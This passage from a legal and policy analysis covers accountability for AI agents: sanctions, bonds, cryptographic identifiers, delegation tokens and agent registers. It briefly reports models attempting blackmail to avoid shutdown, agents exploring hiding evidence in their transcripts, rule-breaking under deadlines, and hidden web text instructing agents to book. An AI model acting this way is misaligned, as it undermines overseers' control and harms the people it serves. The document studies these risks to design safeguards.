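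Coffee worried about companies that can't pay their fines, and about fines whose cost spreads to innocent shareholders, workers and customers. He proposed that a convicted company give new shares to a fund for victims, so that the penalty could draw on its future earnings as well as its cash. An agent's future earnings would be a less reliable source, since a copy could earn them under another name. Companies also respond to penalties because their managers may lose their jobs, and nothing comparable happens inside an agent.

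Giving an agent something to lose could also backfire. The models that attempted blackmail to avoid shutdown behaved as though they had a stake in continuing, and that made them more dangerous. A higher penalty gives an agent more reason to obey the rule, but also more reason to hide evidence of breaking it, as OpenAI's agents explored doing with their transcripts.

Another objection is that changing a model's behaviour through its prompt is not deterrence. Arbel and colleagues could reply that most people also learn about penalties by being told, but an AI agent's principal often controls what the agent is told. An operator who wants cheap toner can leave the law out of the prompt, or mention that audits are rare, which was enough to lower compliance in Okamoto and colleagues' experiment. A false report of a fine would probably have worked as well as a true one. A sanction aimed at the agent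 may therefore influence it only if the principal cooperates, and a principal with a reason to cooperate is already subject to ordinary liability.

Some scholars would prefer agents that obey the law without weighing the penalty. *Superintelligence and Law* draws on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who held that people in a well-functioning legal system judge their own conduct by its rules, whether or not they expect punishment. An agent built this way would not need assets or a fear of deletion to comply, and copies would inherit the disposition along with the weights. Some of the purchasing assistants already behaved somewhat like this, following a command whether or not a fine backed it up. But even these broke the rule to meet a deadline when it was less direct, so a legislature could not yet rely on training alone.

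The remaining objection to punishing machines is that people could escape responsibility by blaming the machine, as Air Canada tried to do with its chatbot. Waltermann (2021), in *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents*, considers this a misconception, because the law can hold both the AI system and the people behind it responsible. She also explains that people can already escape responsibility without any law that punishes machines. In her account of German contract law, an operator who shows that he did not himself break the contract may owe nothing, which leaves the other party with the loss his software caused.

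Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch reach a more cautious conclusion in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They consider cases in which an AI system does something that would be a crime if a human did it, but no person is enough at fault to be convicted. Punishing the system might give its developers and users a reason to be more careful, and might express society's condemnation on behalf of the victims. Abbott and Sarch find no conceptual barrier to such punishment, but they recommend modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, and wider civil liability, because these would achieve much the same with less disruption.

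A bond can be useful whether or not the prospect of losing it affects the agent's behavior. If the operator's own money is at stake, the operator has a reason to choose and supervise the agent carefully. If the agent also takes the loss into account, the bond deters both the operator and the agent. In either case, the marketplace needs a way to identify which bond covers the agent it is dealing with, and to stop the operator from running more copies than the bond can cover.

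## How agent identifiers work

An *agent identifier* is a unique reference to an agent or one of its instances, with information attached, such as who deployed the agent and what it may do. A marketplace that required identifiers could look up which bond covered an agent and count the copies trading under that bond. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares an identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which refers to one aircraft and can be used to find its maintenance and incident records.

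The reference can be a code for the AI system followed by a code for the instance (roughly, the chat session). The attached information, which Chan and colleagues call *attributes*, might include past incidents, test results, the agent's instructions and the name of the agent that started it. They give each instance its own identifier because an attacker may take over one instance of a model but not the others.

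### Why existing records are not enough

A user account identifies only the user, so if someone runs twenty agents through one account, a marketplace cannot tell which of them cheated a seller. The account also doesn't identify anyone on other platforms. Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that malfunctions and spams discussion forums. Each forum can block the agent, but it can continue on the others, and the forums' operators don't know that other forums have the same problem. If the agent presented the same identifier everywhere, its deployer would receive several complaints about one instance and could shut it down.

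A network address identifies a connection, which many agents may share, and a single agent may use several addresses during a task. Programs usually give a name when they contact a website, but any program can give the name of a well-known agent.

A *watermark* is a hidden pattern that marks text or images as AI-generated. It can show that AI produced a message without showing which instance sent it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) warn in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that people can remove or forge watermarks by fairly simple methods. Watermarks also don't cover actions such as bank transfers, which have no text or image to mark.

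A *system card* is a developer's description of a system's abilities and safety tests. An identifier can link to the card, but the card does not identify a particular instance because it covers every instance of the system.

### From issue to revocation

Suppose the company behind the shopping app issues an identifier each time a customer starts an agent. Its software also creates two *keys*, which are long, mathematically related numbers. The agent's software keeps the *private key* secret and uses it to sign messages. The *public key* lets anyone check that a signature came from the matching private key, but it can't produce signatures. The company then signs a statement binding the identifier to the public key.

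When the agent asks a van-hire firm for a booking, it sends the identifier, the company's statement and a signature on the request. The firm checks the company's signature on the statement, then uses the public key in the statement to check the signature on the request. If the signed request includes the time, the firm can also reject a copy that somebody sends a week later.

Chan and colleagues describe three attacks that these checks have to stop. An attacker might alter the identifier on its way to the firm, but ordinary web encryption should prevent this. He might invent an identifier and claim that the shopping company issued it, but he could not produce the company's signature. Or he might attach a genuine identifier to his own agent. This would be easy if the identifier were only a string of characters, because every business the genuine agent had dealt with would have a copy. Key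 binding prevents this, because he does not have the private key needed to sign his request.

The firm still has to trust the shopping company, which can sign a false statement. Honest companies also make mistakes. Chan and colleagues found that by April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the original system card. An identifier linked to that card would have led to outdated information, even if every signature was valid.

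The van-hire firm should store the request and its signatures, since it may need them as evidence. The shopping company has to keep matching records for just as long, or nobody will be able to trace the identifier.

The company can also revoke an identifier, for instance by adding it to a public list of cancelled identifiers. The agent may keep running, but firms that check the list will refuse to deal with it.

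### Permission to act for someone else

An identifier shows which agent is making a request, but the firm also needs to know whether the agent has permission to make it. If a user gives the agent his password, the firm cannot tell the agent from the user. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that logs in to a medical portal with a doctor's credentials. The portal opens the full patient record, including a video assessment, but does not detect that this agent can only read text. The agent makes a diagnosis without the video, and the doctor overlooks its standard warning that it did not use all the available information.

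South and colleagues propose that the user instead sign a *delegation token*, a limited and revocable digital permission. Their design extends OpenID Connect, the standard behind buttons that let people log in to one website with an account from another. The user proves his identity to an OpenID provider, such as Google, and registers his agent there, though the app could handle the registration in the background. The token refers to his identity record and the agent's. It can identify each record by its *hash*, a short code calculated from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file. The token should also include an expiry time or an address where a firm can check whether he has cancelled it.

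Agents often pass on part of a task, so they need a way to pass on part of their permission. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of the same standard, requires that no agent pass on more permission than it has. Under *AgentCap* (2026), the agent that passes on the permission signs the new token. A token must also expire no later than its parent, or it would grant permission that nobody still had. In *SentinelAgent* (2026), the chain of tokens must begin with a human, and each later token contains the hash of the previous one, so nobody can remove or replace a token unnoticed.

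Suppose a man allows his shopping agent to spend $500 on a dishwasher and its delivery. The shopping agent gives $100 of this to a delivery company's agent, which asks a third agent to compare van-hire prices.

| Signed by | Given to | Permission | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man | Shopping agent | Spend up to $500 on a dishwasher and its delivery | Friday, 6 pm |
| Shopping agent | Delivery agent | Spend up to $100 on the delivery | Thursday, 6 pm |
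| Delivery agent | Price-checking agent | Read van-hire prices, spend nothing | Wednesday, 6 pm |

On Wednesday afternoon, a van-hire firm accepts a $90 booking for a van on Saturday, but the dishwasher has to arrive on Friday. The man refuses to pay. The firm's records contain the request and the chain of tokens, so an investigator can start by checking which key signed the request.

If the key was the price-checking agent's, the firm should have refused the booking, because that agent's token did not allow any spending. South and colleagues point to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted. Under the Act, if one party ignores an agreed security procedure that would have caught an error, the other party may be able to escape its consequences. The man could rely on this rule if the firm had agreed to check tokens.

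If the delivery agent's key signed the request, the amount was within its $100 limit. The investigator follows the hash in its token to the shopping agent's token, and from there to the man's. She finds that each agent passed on no more permission than it had, so the fault probably lies in how the delivery agent used its own. She can go straight to the delivery company for its logs. These might show that the price-checking agent reported the wrong date, or that a van-hire website contained hidden text instructing visiting agents to book. If the identifiers lead to named companies, she avoids the long series of court orders that tracing might otherwise require.

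A firm that receives a token has to check the whole chain each time. *AgentCap* starts with the newest token and works back to the original permission, checking at every step whether someone has revoked the token. If the man cancels his permission, all the later tokens stop working too. *HDP* (2026) describes a lighter format that a recipient can verify with only the issuer's public key and a code for the current session. This helps when the recipient cannot contact the issuer, but the recipient cannot tell from this check whether the man cancelled his permission a minute ago. Short expiry times limit how long a token can be used after he cancels.

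Narrowing each token does not limit total spending. The shopping agent, which has a $500 limit, could sign six $100 tokens that together allow $600. The delivery agent could also spend $90 twice under its $100 limit. *Bounded Agents* (2026) explains that established delegation methods set an agent's permissions when the token is issued, but whether an action is safe may depend on what the agent has already done. Somebody therefore has to keep a running total. The payment service could do this well if every purchase goes through it, and fifty copies of the delivery agent would then share a single $100 limit.

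Software can reliably enforce only precise limits. It can check "$100" but may struggle with "on the delivery". South and colleagues suggest that users describe their limits in plain language, have a language model turn them into formal rules and approve those rules. They would rely mainly on lists of the files, accounts and websites an agent may use, because these are easier to specify than acceptable tasks. A user may still miss a mistake in the translation, and an attacker may trick the model into writing a rule that is too broad.

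### When agents copy, split or merge

If every instance has its own identifier, an agent could lose its history by becoming a new instance. Chan and colleagues propose that deployers record how instances descend from one another.

| Event | Identifier | Linked to |
|---|---|---|
| A user starts a new conversation | New | Nothing |
| A user reopens a saved conversation | Unchanged | No link needed |
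| A conversation splits into two branches | A new one for each branch | The original conversation |
| Several instances combine into one system | New | Each of those instances |
| A user trains a system further | A new code for the system | The original system |
| An agent starts another agent | New | The agent that started it |

In the earlier example, an agent promised a seller $250 for her dishwasher, and its deployer then copied it with the whole conversation. The two copies would have different identifiers, both linked to the instance that made the promise. The seller could show that both copies came from the agent she had dealt with and that the same deployer was running them, although the links would not determine which copy had to buy the dishwasher.

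In another of Chan and colleagues' examples, a user starts an agent, which creates other agents through several AI providers and has them make scam phone calls. The telephone company records each caller's identifier, and the police follow the links back to the first agent and its user. The police might have found the user anyway by tracing network addresses, so Chan and colleagues claim only that identifiers would save time. A scammer could also choose providers that don't issue identifiers, unless the telephone company refused calls without one.

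The family tree has gaps wherever a deployer cannot see the copying. If a user pastes an old conversation into a new one, the new instance will have no recorded ancestor. Deployers could search for such copies by comparing the text of conversations, but Chan and colleagues consider this invasive and think it may be appropriate only where the stakes are high. Someone running an open-weight model on their own computer can also copy an agent without any deployer knowing.

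Even a complete record would not show which instances share a goal. In the Hugging Face attack, PHASEONE10841's successor was a separate instance that took over through messages between agents, so the family tree would not link the two. These records are therefore better evidence of thin identity than of thick.

### What a valid chain proves

If every signature in the van-hire chain is valid, someone with the man's private key authorised the shopping agent's key, which authorised the delivery agent's key, which signed the booking. This may be enough for a court to work out which people and companies to question. The chain also helps the van-hire firm. A principal can be responsible, under the agency-law doctrine of *apparent authority*, for acts that an outsider reasonably believed he had authorised. South and colleagues think a verifiable token would reduce the need to argue about whether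 an act appeared to be authorised.

The chain does not prove which AI system made the decision. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) points out that an operator can register an agent, build a good reputation and then secretly replace the model with a malicious one while keeping the same key. SPIFFE, an established standard for identifying software, can show which program is running but not which model weights it uses. Ramil and colleagues propose comparing an agent's behaviour over time with the behaviour expected of its declared model. This might catch a crude replacement, but a model that misbehaved only rarely could probably pass.

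Attackers can also steal keys. In September 2026, the US technical standards agency NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens. *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the guidelines cite a case in which foreign attackers stole a company's signing key and forged tokens that let them read government email. The attackers took more than 60,000 emails from one agency. A thief with the delivery agent's key could spend only what remained of its $100, but someone who stole an issuer's key could create any number of agents that appear genuine.

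Operators may also share keys on purpose. If the delivery company gives all its agents the same key, a signature identifies the company but not the agent. Giving each instance its own key solves this, but the company then has to create, protect and cancel far more keys. Chan and colleagues worry that people who trust identifiers too much will accuse innocent users who lack the money or expertise to defend themselves. They advise investigators not to treat an identifier as conclusive.

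A valid signature is also weak evidence that the man wanted the van. Fisher (2026), in *Back to the Future*, a post on NIST's website, discusses requiring people to approve an agent's actions one at a time. The post warns, as @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* reports, that frequent requests may lead people to approve without reading, which makes it harder to hold them to what they approved. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* describes the identity company iProov's related concern that an agent may present a valid passkey (a cryptographic replacement for a password) although nobody has checked that the user intended this particular action.

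Tokens pass on permission but may leave out information. In the flood example, the assistant could have given the home-control agent a valid token to open the water valve without passing on the plumber's warning. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that agents may summarise or lose context each time they delegate a task. South and colleagues suggest that the receiving agent reply with its own statement of what it is allowed to do, for the user or the first agent to approve. This would reveal a misunderstanding about permission, but not that a warning was missing.

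### Central issuers and self-issued identifiers

South and colleagues' design relies on an OpenID provider to confirm identities to everyone else. Businesses already have reliable software for this, including ways to revoke tokens. But users may have to sign in separately to each service, and the provider can see which services each agent uses.

A *decentralised identifier* does not require a central issuer. The agent's software creates a public key and a matching private key, and derives the identifier from the public key. It then publishes a document containing the public key, generally on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls. The agent proves the identifier is its own by signing with the private key. Ramil and colleagues think this suits agents because they can copy themselves and disappear at machine speed, and they operate across platforms that do not trust one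 another and have no common registrar.

But a key does not reveal who controls it. Ramil and colleagues assume that attackers can register valid identifiers at negligible cost, which recreates Friedman and Resnick's problem of cheap pseudonyms. So a marketplace would still want a statement from someone it trusts, such as a bank that has checked the operator's name.

*Verifiable credentials* are a standard format for signed statements of this kind. They let an agent disclose only what a business needs to know. For example, an agent can show that a real company is responsible for it without naming the company. South and colleagues expect that the most practical systems will often combine these credentials with OpenID, because replacing existing login systems would take a lot of work.

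*Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web* (Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses the risk of *identity shedding*, in which an agent keeps its abilities and money but discards the identity attached to its debts and sanctions. It proposes *soulbound tokens*, credentials that the holder cannot transfer. An agent's history and obligations would stay attached to its token, so an operator could not simply sell a clean record to someone banned from a marketplace.

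However, he could hand over the private key, which would let the buyer act under the old identity. He could also abandon a token with a bad record and apply for a new one. Soulbound tokens would therefore stop operators from shedding identities only if businesses refused agents without one and issuers recognised operators who had held one before. Friedman and Resnick's certificates depended on similar conditions.

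People who run agents on their own computers would also need a way to get identifiers, or they might lose access to services that require them. Chan and colleagues suggest a model like Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically issues free certificates to websites. Let's Encrypt checks that an applicant controls a web address but doesn't verify the applicant's identity. An equivalent for agents could show that the same key was used for two visits, but it would not give an investigator the operator's name.

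### Adoption by the end of 2026

Many online services use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one service limited access to their account on another. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that OAuth assumes a person is present to consent and that permission is passed on only once. If businesses use it unchanged for agents, each agent either reuses the user's token or gets a long-lasting key that grants too much access. As of April 2026, the paper found no widely deployed token format with a delegation chain that others could verify cryptographically.

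Prakash (2026) found in *AIP* that neither Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which connects AI systems to tools, nor Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol verified an agent's identity. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) explain in *Who Governs the Machine?* that an agent using Google's protocol publishes a card listing its abilities. Other agents use the card to decide whether to give it a task, but the card alone does not prove who operates the agent.

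Checking a chain takes very little time. When Prakash added one to a group of agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the total time increased by 2.35 milliseconds, or less than 0.1%. His system also rejected all 600 attacks he tried. He was testing his own design, so an independent trial would be stronger evidence.

Getting businesses to agree on a format is likely to be harder. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that they would need tools that accept the tokens and a common vocabulary for permissions. It describes narrowing permission at every step as an intuition shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus. According to *InterSAGE* (2026), the HDP format had become an Internet-Draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, so this does not imply the organisation's endorsement.

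Signatures on ordinary web requests are simpler, and some companies have started using them. Under a proposal called Web Bot Auth, an agent signs its requests and the website checks the signatures against a public key that the agent's provider published. OpenAI began signing requests from its ChatGPT agent in 2025. The website can tell from the signature that a request came from OpenAI's service, but not which customer or instance made it.

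Payment companies have a stronger reason to record the customer's consent, because they have to resolve disputes over purchases. In September 2025, Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol with more than 60 partner organisations. The protocol uses signed *mandates* to record what a user has authorised an agent to buy. The following month, Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol, which uses signed web requests to help merchants recognise approved agents. These launches are evidence of commercial interest, but not of how many purchases are now signed.

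NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a concept paper on agent identity, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, on 5 February 2026 and accepted comments until 2 April. NCCoE asked basic questions, such as whether information about an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task, and how to issue and revoke keys. It received more than 600 responses. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity work, said more respondents wanted to adapt existing standards than to replace them.

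*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) set out ten principles on 27 October, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these principles, each agent should have its own identity, separate from its user's and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions.

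NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle. It plans demonstrations for businesses and consumers, followed by a practical guide. NCCoE still invites comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, with no fixed deadline. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies must now use instead of AI.) The principles are guidance, so they do not oblige private companies to give their agents identifiers.

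## Registering agents and the duty to identify them

An identifier is useful to a victim only if it leads to a person or company. In the van-hire dispute, the investigator could go straight to the delivery company because the identifiers led to named companies. If she had found only a valid key, she would have needed a *register*, a record kept by a public or private body that links agent identifiers to the people or companies responsible for the agents. Lawmakers have to decide whether operators must register, who may look up a name, and what to require of *gatekeepers*, businesses such as banks, cloud providers and platforms that can refuse service to an unidentified agent.

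### Who would keep the record

US employers must check that new staff are allowed to work, and banks must check that a company is registered before opening an account for it. *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents* (Hadfield, 2024) proposes similar checks for AI agents. Operators would have to register any agent that trades online, and anyone doing business with the agent would have to verify its registration. In one version of the proposal, a named person or company would be responsible for each agent, and the agent would have to disclose that name in every transaction.

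Part of her argument is that even if a victim could trace every act to a human, doing so would take time and money, and people enforce rules less often when enforcement is expensive.

In her 2026 article, Hadfield argues that the identification must be public, durable and traceable. She accepts that private registers can govern dealings between their own members, but thinks they cannot handle claims by outsiders. A public register could also work as an off switch. If the government revoked an agent's registration, law-abiding businesses would stop dealing with it, and the agent would lose most of its economic value even if it kept running.

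Hadfield concedes that the law would have to define what counts as one instance of an agent, since software can run in several places at once, disappear and reappear. She thinks this is feasible because the law already draws artificial boundaries, for example by requiring a company to dissolve formally before it stops existing. But a company has officers who can file for dissolution, while an instance may end within minutes without anyone notifying the registrar.

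In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) proposes making registration voluntary and rewarding operators who register. His register would run on a blockchain and have three tiers. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration also records defined attributes and brings legal protections. For full registration, the operator must post a bond through a *smart contract*, a program that can pay out money when set conditions are met. The operator must also adopt a *Ricardian contract*, an agreement that both people and software can read, for resolving disputes. Werbach expects the records to make agents insurable, giving operators another reason to register.

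One reward for registering is limited liability, which caps what the operator can lose. Courts could set the cap aside in cases of abuse, as they sometimes do with company owners. The cap is a strong incentive to register, but it brings back the judgment-proof problem. If operators received it at the standard tier, which requires no bond, a victim might easily identify the agent and still collect almost nothing.

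Hadfield and colleagues describe a third design, a register that would need no new law or government body. It came out of a workshop on 8 and 9 August 2026 with 25 participants from universities, AI companies, industry, and standards and regulatory bodies.

| Design | What goes on the register | Who keeps it | Who may look | What happens to an unregistered agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield | Each autonomous agent and, in one version, the person or company responsible for it | A public authority | Anyone dealing with the agent | Businesses have a duty to check, so it loses most of its trade |
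| Werbach | Each agent, with more detail at higher tiers | A decentralised network | The legal system, and others if the blockchain is open to them | It misses out on legal protections |
| August 2026 workshop | Each agent, its principal and a profile | A third party | Anyone can check that an identifier exists, but the name stays hidden | Each business decides whether to deal with it |

### How the workshop's register would work

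Suppose a man asks the shopping app for a used dishwasher, and the app uses the workshop's system. Before the agent contacts any sellers, it registers with a third party and names the man as its principal. It receives a *pairwise pseudonymous identifier* from the register, which is tied to the man but does not reveal his name. Hadfield and colleagues compare this to a licence plate, which means little to a passer-by but can be traced to the car's owner.

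The register also stores an *agent profile*. It includes a "bill of materials" listing the agent's provider, the models it uses and the tests they have been through. The profile also identifies the principal and records what the agent may do and who authorised it. It can include other details, such as the agent's goal.

When the agent makes an offer, the seller can ignore its identity, confirm that the register issued the identifier, or ask for parts of the profile. If she is selling a used dishwasher, she might only confirm the identifier. A bank would probably ask for the principal's name before letting the agent move a large sum. Hadfield and colleagues want stricter requirements for riskier actions, such as opening bank accounts, renting AI chips or synthesising biological materials.

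If a profile query showed the seller that the agent is authorized to spend up to $300, she would have little reason to accept $250. The register could avoid this by returning only a yes or no on whether the agent is authorized to pay the agreed price.

Suppose the agent agrees to buy, the seller hires a van, and the agent then backs out. The name of the man it acts for may be in a *data escrow*, held by a neutral third party. The third party would release his name, or whatever part of the record she needed, in response to due process of law. In the earlier example of tracing through a relay service and a cloud company, she needed three court orders and 18 weeks just to learn which AI provider to ask. Here, one order could give her his name. If that order took six weeks, a provider that deletes its logs after 30 days would have deleted the agent's instructions by then. The bill of materials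 would help, because she could use it to find out at once which provider to ask to preserve the instructions.

In existing identity standards, "pairwise" means that each business receives a different identifier for the same user, so businesses cannot combine their records. This protects the man's privacy but makes the agent's wrongdoing harder to notice. If eleven sellers each saw a different identifier, they could not tell that the same agent had told all of them the sale was agreed. They could have noticed this with a licence plate, because everybody sees the same number. The registrar could recognise the pattern if the sellers complained to it, but Hadfield and colleagues do not assign anyone to collect complaints.

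They also don't say who would run or pay for the register, how it would check the principal's name, or how long it would keep the record after an agent stopped running. A dishonest principal might register under a shell company's name or a stolen identity, or abandon an identifier after cheating someone and ask for another. The registrar could refuse because it knows who is behind both identifiers, but another registrar might not know this. Hadfield and colleagues want the system to record how agents copy and merge, and to work for agents that last from 20 milliseconds to 20 years, but they don't specify how.

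The legal process is just as uncertain. "Due process" could mean a court order in every case or a cheaper procedure, such as a tribunal that handles small claims online. The seller has lost $80, so only the cheaper procedure would be worth using. If the register were in another country, she might need an order from a foreign court to get access to it.

### Speech, surveillance and the registrar's power

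A general duty to register agents would cover agents that publish opinions. In *Talley v. California* (1960), the US Supreme Court considered a similar duty, a Los Angeles ordinance that required handbills to carry the names and addresses of the people who wrote and distributed them. The city defended the ordinance as a way to identify those responsible for fraud, false advertising and libel. The court struck it down because it applied to every handbill, whether or not anyone suspected such a wrong.

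The workshop's design partly addresses this objection, because readers would see only a pseudonym and a judge could require evidence of wrongdoing before releasing the name, as US courts already do when someone sues an anonymous author. But the author must still give a registrar a name before publishing anything, and a whistleblower may reasonably fear that the name will leak. A legislature could avoid most of the problem by requiring registration only for transactions. Such a law would not have helped Shambaugh, though, because MJ Rathbun published its article without buying or selling anything.

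A register can enable surveillance even if nobody releases the name of the person behind an agent. If businesses check an agent's identifier with the registrar each time they meet it, the registrar can see which businesses the agent contacts and when. For example, it might see that one man's agent contacted a pharmacy, a divorce lawyer and a trade union within a month. The registrar could instead issue the agent a signed statement that businesses can check without contacting the registrar. The registrar would then learn much less, but businesses would take longer to find out that a registration had been revoked.

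Police would also want access to a register of agents. Arbel and colleagues compare identity checks on agents to those that hotels make on guests. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that let police inspect hotel registers on demand. It held that the hotel must have a chance to challenge the demand before a neutral decision-maker. This protects the hotel's interest in its records. A law on agent registers would have to settle whether the principal, whose name is in the register, can also object.

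A register that links pseudonyms to names would be a valuable target for thieves. From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments. In 2011, hackers took the details of about 35 million users from one of the country's biggest internet companies. The Constitutional Court struck down the rule in 2012. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge that centralised registers increase the risk of exposing sensitive information, and propose limiting what the registers collect. It would also help if different organisations held the identifiers and the names, so that a thief would have to break into both.

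If every business had to refuse unregistered agents, revoking a registration would be an effective way to shut an agent down, but it would also give the registrar great power. A mistaken revocation could close a company whose work depends on its agents. The company would need a quick appeal and perhaps permission to keep operating in the meantime, though the same permission would let fraudsters keep operating while they appealed.

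Some proposals try to divide this power. Drake's Internet-Draft separates setting the rules from running the register, and lets competing registrars deal with applicants. An operator who gets poor service from one registrar can go to another. But registrars that earn a fee from each applicant may compete by asking fewer questions.

Drake also limits the supply of identities. At the higher levels of assurance, each identity must be tied to a separate physical device that its manufacturer vouches for. Fifty identities would require fifty devices, which makes it costly for an operator to return under a new name. But an operator can choose a lower level that needs only software, so the limit works only if businesses insist on a higher level.

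Dyson, in *A critical and timely question*, describes a plan to register agents through the internet's naming system. An organisation called ACF hopes to run the register for addresses ending in .agent, and must apply to ICANN, which coordinates internet names. Dyson compares the proposed register to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which holds public companies to account partly through external audits. Agents could still operate without a .agent address, much as private companies operate without the disclosures required of public ones. The plan would therefore help people who prefer to deal with accountable agents, but it would not cover agents whose operators want to hide.

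### Why voluntary registration might fail

Arbel and colleagues propose a national register of A-corps, companies that humans would own and AI agents would run. Each entry would include the owner, the A-corp's public keys and the limits on what each of its agents may do. A business could check in a fraction of a second whether an agent had authority for a $10,000 purchase. A purchase above the agent's limit would fail, like a card payment above the cardholder's limit. They expect many businesses to demand registration even if no law requires it, especially before they lend money or sign a long contract.

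But they give four reasons why a voluntary register would not be enough. One is that many victims never chose to deal with the agent. A pedestrian hit by an AI-operated vehicle had no chance to check beforehand whether the agent was registered, and neither did the defence contractor whose network the agents used in the home-internet story.

An agent could also present forged credentials or falsely claim to belong to an A-corp. Businesses that want to deal only with registered agents need to be able to detect such deception, and the law needs to punish it.

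Market pressure for identification disappears when both sides of a deal prefer secrecy. Someone selling illegal goods may prefer an anonymous buyer, and a platform may be happy to host AI-generated content without asking where it came from.

Even a well-meaning business may choose not to check who its customers are. Checks cost money, delay sales and drive away customers who will not identify themselves. A business that never checks can also say later that it did not know. Arbel and colleagues call this wilful blindness, and think only a legal duty to ask will overcome it.

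They therefore propose that an agent taking economically significant actions would have to act through a registered A-corp and present its credentials, and that the businesses and platforms it deals with would have to verify those credentials. The business would not ordinarily learn the owner's name, just as a shop that accepts a credit card does not need the bank to identify the cardholder. Investigators could obtain the name later through legal process.

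The penalties would have to outweigh the advantages of anonymity. Arbel and colleagues suggest making a business that fails to verify an agent jointly liable for the harm it causes, excluding unregistered agents from the legitimate financial system, and punishing forged credentials with civil and criminal penalties. Joint liability would let a victim collect damages from the business even if nobody found the operator. A lighter version would apply only to high-risk areas such as finance, healthcare, critical infrastructure and driving.

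Arbel and colleagues say that people acting for themselves would face no new checks. This is hard to achieve because a business has to know whether its customer is an agent before it can ask for an agent's credentials, and some agents already make their visits look like a person's. If the duty applied only when a business knew it was dealing with an agent, the business could avoid it by not looking. If it applied whenever the business should have known, a careful business might ask every customer to prove that they are human. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge this burden on people. They cite a report by the internet company Cloudflare that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human, which suggests how much a business might have to sort through.

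In *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents*, Broughel criticises the reliance on gatekeepers. He points out that an agent with nobody behind it cannot obey a duty to register, so in practice the duty falls on the companies that sell it computing power or handle its payments. His title recalls Operation Choke Point, a US Justice Department investigation, begun in 2013, of banks that processed payments for merchants the department considered likely to commit fraud. Critics said banks protected themselves by dropping lawful customers, such as payday lenders.

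The same could happen with agents. Suppose a cloud company earns $20 a month from a small operator and could be liable for $100,000 if the operator's registration was false. It would lose money on average if the chance of incurring that liability were higher than one in 5,000 each month. It might turn away every small operator rather than investigate them. A legislature could reduce this risk by protecting any business that had checked the register properly, even if the entry was wrong.

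### The case for starting voluntarily

Despite these weaknesses, a voluntary register could start sooner, because companies could combine existing and proposed standards without waiting for a legislature. Hadfield and colleagues note that these standards already support signed claims about an agent, permissions that users can revoke, proof that a user intended a payment, and lasting records of what an agent did.

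They could also find out which records are useful before the law sets which ones are required. A law that required a permanent entry for every agent might force operators to register millions that ran for only a few seconds. A law that required only companies to register would be simpler to follow, but the records might reveal too little about which agent had acted.

When registration is voluntary, an agent's absence from the register can also be evidence of fraud, provided honest agents are more likely to register. Suppose a marketplace has 900 honest agents and 100 fraudulent ones, and 80% of the honest agents register but only 10% of the fraudulent ones do. The register then contains 720 honest agents and 10 fraudulent ones. Of the 270 unregistered agents, 90 are fraudulent, which is one third, compared with 10% of the marketplace as a whole.

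| | Honest | Fraudulent | Share that are fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered | 720 | 10 | 1.4% |
| Unregistered | 180 | 90 | 33.3% |

A seller who refuses unregistered agents would avoid nine in ten of the fraudulent ones, but she would also turn away one honest agent in five. The more sellers do this, the more reason honest operators have to register. But the example assumes that registering is harder for fraudsters than for honest operators. If fraudsters could register under invented names for a few dollars, they would, and the register would no longer help sellers avoid them.

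No general law required websites to adopt signed certificates, but site owners did so after browsers began warning visitors about sites without encryption. A few large platforms could put the same pressure on agents. This method works best against operators who want access to those platforms, and hardly at all against someone using agents to break into a home network.

Hadfield took part in the workshop, although its register is the kind of private system that she thinks cannot handle outsiders' claims. The positions are compatible if the private register comes first and a public one follows. Werbach, by contrast, hopes that legal protections and insurance will keep his system growing without a mandate. His approach would give operators a reason to keep their entries accurate, if they lost their protection for false ones. But it gives criminals little reason to register, because they don't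 need limited liability if nobody can find them.

### What the law required at the end of 2026

As of December 2026, no country or US state appeared to require operators to register individual AI agents. The laws in force or about to take effect mostly require companies to disclose that a system is AI, or to register themselves or their products.

The EU's AI Act has required a basic disclosure since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people must design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A dishwasher seller in the EU should therefore learn that the buyer is software, but she need not be told who sent it. If she also used an agent, the duty might not apply to the sale, because neither agent would be interacting directly with a person.

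The Act's logging and database duties would reveal more, but they apply only to high-risk uses. Systems for these uses must record events automatically, and companies must keep the logs for at least six months. Before selling a system for most of the Act's listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, a provider must also register it in an EU database, giving its own name and contact details. Much of the database will be public. Each entry covers a whole system, so a million instances could share one entry.

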